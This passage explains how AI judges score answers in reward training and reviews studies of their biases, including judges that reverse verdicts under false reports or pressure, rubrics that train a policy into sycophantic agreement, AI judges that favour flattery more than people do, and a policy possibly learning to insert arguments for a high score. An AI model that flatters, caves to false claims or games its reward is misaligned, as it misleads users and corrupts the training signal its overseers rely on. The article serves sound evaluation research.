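1. The model wrote two answers to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. An AI judge read the prompt, both answers and one of the principles, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better.
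3. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, mixed with human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. They optimised the policy against the reward model, as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human judgments of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older assistant had learned from people who rewarded evasiveness. Human raters given the new instructions might have produced much of the same improvement.

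Many newer systems use the judge's score directly as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends a rubric, a list of marking criteria that a judge can check one at a time, with more weight on factual correctness than on style. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right dose of a drug, 3 for mentioning a dangerous interaction and 1 for a clear layout. A clearly laid out answer with the wrong dose and no mention of the interaction earns 1 point out of 9, if the judge recognises that the dose is wrong.

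### The case for AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it is cheap enough to score every answer a policy produces during training. If developers change what they want, they can rewrite the judge's instructions without collecting new labels. They can also give the judge a correct answer to compare against, ask about each criterion separately, and run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends all three precautions, but rates human experts as more reliable in specialised fields and better at subjective nuance.

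Instructions don't remove every bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told AI judges to ignore the order and length of the answers, then altered one feature of a comparison at a time. To allow for chance, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same comparison again. Five of the judges were models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

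These five judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, whereas many older judges did so. But all five sometimes switched to the worse answer when the researchers padded the better one. The benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues adapted would have missed this fault because it padded only the worse answer, and a judge that dislikes padding still chooses correctly in that case. Emotional language and invented citations still affected some verdicts.

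Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges but did worse. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A developer who switches to such a judge to save money may therefore bring back biases that the larger models have mostly lost.

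### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

In the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, people failed to object to 91% of swapped answers. Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. Each judged 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, then Wu replied to the verdict in different ways and recorded how often the judge accepted what the reply said. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Command-A, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Large and Small, Qwen 2.5 72B, and two sizes of Qwen3.

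| Wu's reply | How often the judges went along |
|---|---|
| Calmly named the other answer as the judge's choice | At most 1.5% of trials for nine judges, 4.1% to 33.0% for the other six |
| The same false report, after a verdict with no explanation | Significantly more often for four judges; DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7% |
| Called the other answer much better and asked the judge to reconsider | A median of 91.4% of trials |

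The median covers thirteen judges. Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false report.

When DeepSeek-R1 gave no explanation, it accepted the false report about half the time, even though the letter of its choice was still in the conversation. Wu infers that some judges catch a false report only by comparing it with the text of their earlier explanation. Six judges rejected nearly all the false reports even without an explanation. The human participants had a harder task because they had no record of their choice.

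The result under pressure is striking, but it is weak evidence about the labels that AI judges normally produce, because a training system usually asks for one verdict and doesn't challenge it. A reversed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake either, since many HH-RLHF pairs are close in quality, and Wu did not report whether the revised choices were better or worse. The result would matter more if a policy learned to include arguments for a high score in its answers, because the judge would then read that pressure as part of the answer.

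### Newer judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.1, on borderline judgments, such as whether a reply was safe or whether a person had written a text. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to it altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

A single scripted challenge changed 14% to 32% of verdicts when the judge had two options, and 0.5% to 22% when it used a five-point scale. The most effective challenge was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Averaged over the challenges, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. When another AI model argued with the judge for ten rounds, the judge changed about half of its verdicts.

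These rates are far below Wu's 91.4%, which suggests that newer judges are less likely to change their verdicts when challenged. But the tasks and the wording of the challenges also differed, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites similar evidence from a question-answering benchmark of 22 models, in which an older model followed a false claim from an authority on 80% of questions and advanced models did so on at most 11%.

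*Jagged Judges* also reports that 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, and concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. The figures don't quite establish that, because a judge that is right in 60% of yes-or-no cases and then changes verdicts at random will also make 60% of its changes for the worse. The pressure may have carried no useful information. The researchers didn't test people under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether human raters would have kept their verdicts more often.

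### Values that turn into agreement

A judge can also favour sycophantic answers because its written instructions reward them, as in the experiment described earlier, in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics for values such as supportiveness. They deliberately looked for values that would cause trouble:

1. They started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations.
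2. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a model sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. More than half of the labels, 2,072, scored at least 3 out of 5.
3. The researchers kept 200 labels that combined a high score with frequent use. For each, Claude read 20 pairs of answers and predicted whether a judge devoted to that value would prefer the sycophantic answer or the appropriate one.
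4. From the 50 values with the strongest predicted lean towards sycophancy, the researchers chose 20 that differed in meaning.

Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics for each value and its opposite. Under the supportiveness rubric, the best answers "validate [the user's] views", and answers that challenged those views lost marks. Under the opposite rubric, the best answers challenged the user when warranted.

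During training, the policy, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each one a score from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to a reward between 0 and 1. The strength of the push towards or away from an answer was

(its reward − the average reward of the eight) / the standard deviation of the eight rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in scores the same effect as a large one. If seven answers score 3 and one scores 4, the higher-scoring answer gets a push of about 2.6. It would get the same push if it scored 5 and the others scored 1. A rubric that gives a validating answer one extra point can therefore have a strong effect when the eight answers are otherwise equal.

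After 1,000 steps, the gap in inappropriate agreement averaged 2.95 percentage points. It went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

That effect is modest given how blunt the instructions were. For example, the "user compliance" rubric penalised any answer that corrected the user's claims, which is close to a definition of sycophancy. But training covered only about 16,000 prompts, and a longer run might have widened the gap.

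Among the values the researchers drew at random, emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "intellectual objectivity" or "realistic expectations" reduced it. The study therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model sycophantic, but not how often ordinary rubrics do so. Developers can read a rubric before using it and remove a line that penalises correction, but they have no such text to inspect for a human rater's habits.

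### The same answers judged by people and by AI

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave people and AI judges the same material. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took 100 questions in which a user expressed an opinion and created two versions of each answer, one more flattering than the other. Three people judged each pair, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured the preference for longer answers in spoken conversations.

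| Study | Preference measured | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Chose the more flattering answer | about 50% | about 75–85% |
| *Judging the Judges* | Chose the formatted answer | 57% | 74–97% for four judges; the fifth was close to the human figure |
| *MTalk-Bench* | Tilt towards the longer answer | +12.9% | +17.3% |

AI judges showed a stronger preference than people did in all three studies, and the result for flattery is the most worrying. If a reward model learned from pairs in which the judge chose the flattering answer 80% of the time, and could not distinguish the justified choices from the others, it would score flattery 1.39 higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. At an optimisation pressure of β = 2, a base policy that flattered half the time would then flatter 94% of the time. Training on the people's choices, which were evenly split, would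 have left the rate at 50%.

However, the flattering answers in this study mostly praised the user and the question, so preferring them is not the same as preferring false claims. The human figure for formatting is also rough, because it comes from 30 pairs judged by two people, one of whom was the paper's first author.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of an answer's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. This shows that AI judges equate verbosity with length more than people do, not that they prefer long answers. The 2026 judges that disfavored padded answers suggest that some AI judges now dislike long ones.

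None of these studies compares how people and AI judges respond to a confident tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tone and fake citations, but had no human ratings of the same answers. It is therefore unknown whether current AI judges trust a confident mistake more or less than human raters do.

### Removed, inherited or exchanged errors

AI judges remove much of the random error that comes from fatigue and inattention. The judges in *Jagged Judges* mostly repeated their verdicts even on borderline cases, and a judge that reads every answer in full avoids the errors people make when they skim to save time. But consistency also removes some of the protection that disagreement among human raters provides. When one rater in five favors flattery, the other four limit the damage, whereas a bias toward flattery in a developer's only judge affects every label.

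Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. By the formula given earlier for raters who share working conditions, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth only about 1.5 independent judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Averaging over judges or reversing the order of answers would not correct this shared error.

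AI judges may also inherit errors from people. Many were themselves trained with RLHF, and Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained on human judgments of helpfulness. Inheritance alone doesn't easily explain the results for flattery, because the reward models in the same study, which learned directly from preference data, favoured flattering answers only about as often as people did. Optimisation during the judges' own training could have enlarged a slight human preference for flattery, or the preference could have come from another stage. Testing a model as a judge on the same pairs before and after its preference training would help to separate these explanations.

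On this evidence, developers who replace human raters with AI judges mostly exchange one set of errors for another. They get fewer careless labels but more uniform biases, some stronger than people's. The new errors are easier to study because a developer can run thousands of altered comparisons through a judge in an afternoon, as Lukassen and colleagues did on a large scale. Human raters would be too slow and expensive for this, and would soon notice the repetition.

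Developers could also use disagreement among judges to choose which cases to send to people. In *Jagged Judges*, pressure most often changed verdicts on the cases where the nine models initially disagreed. But a bias that all the judges share produces no disagreement, so developers also need careful human labels on some of the cases where the judges agree.
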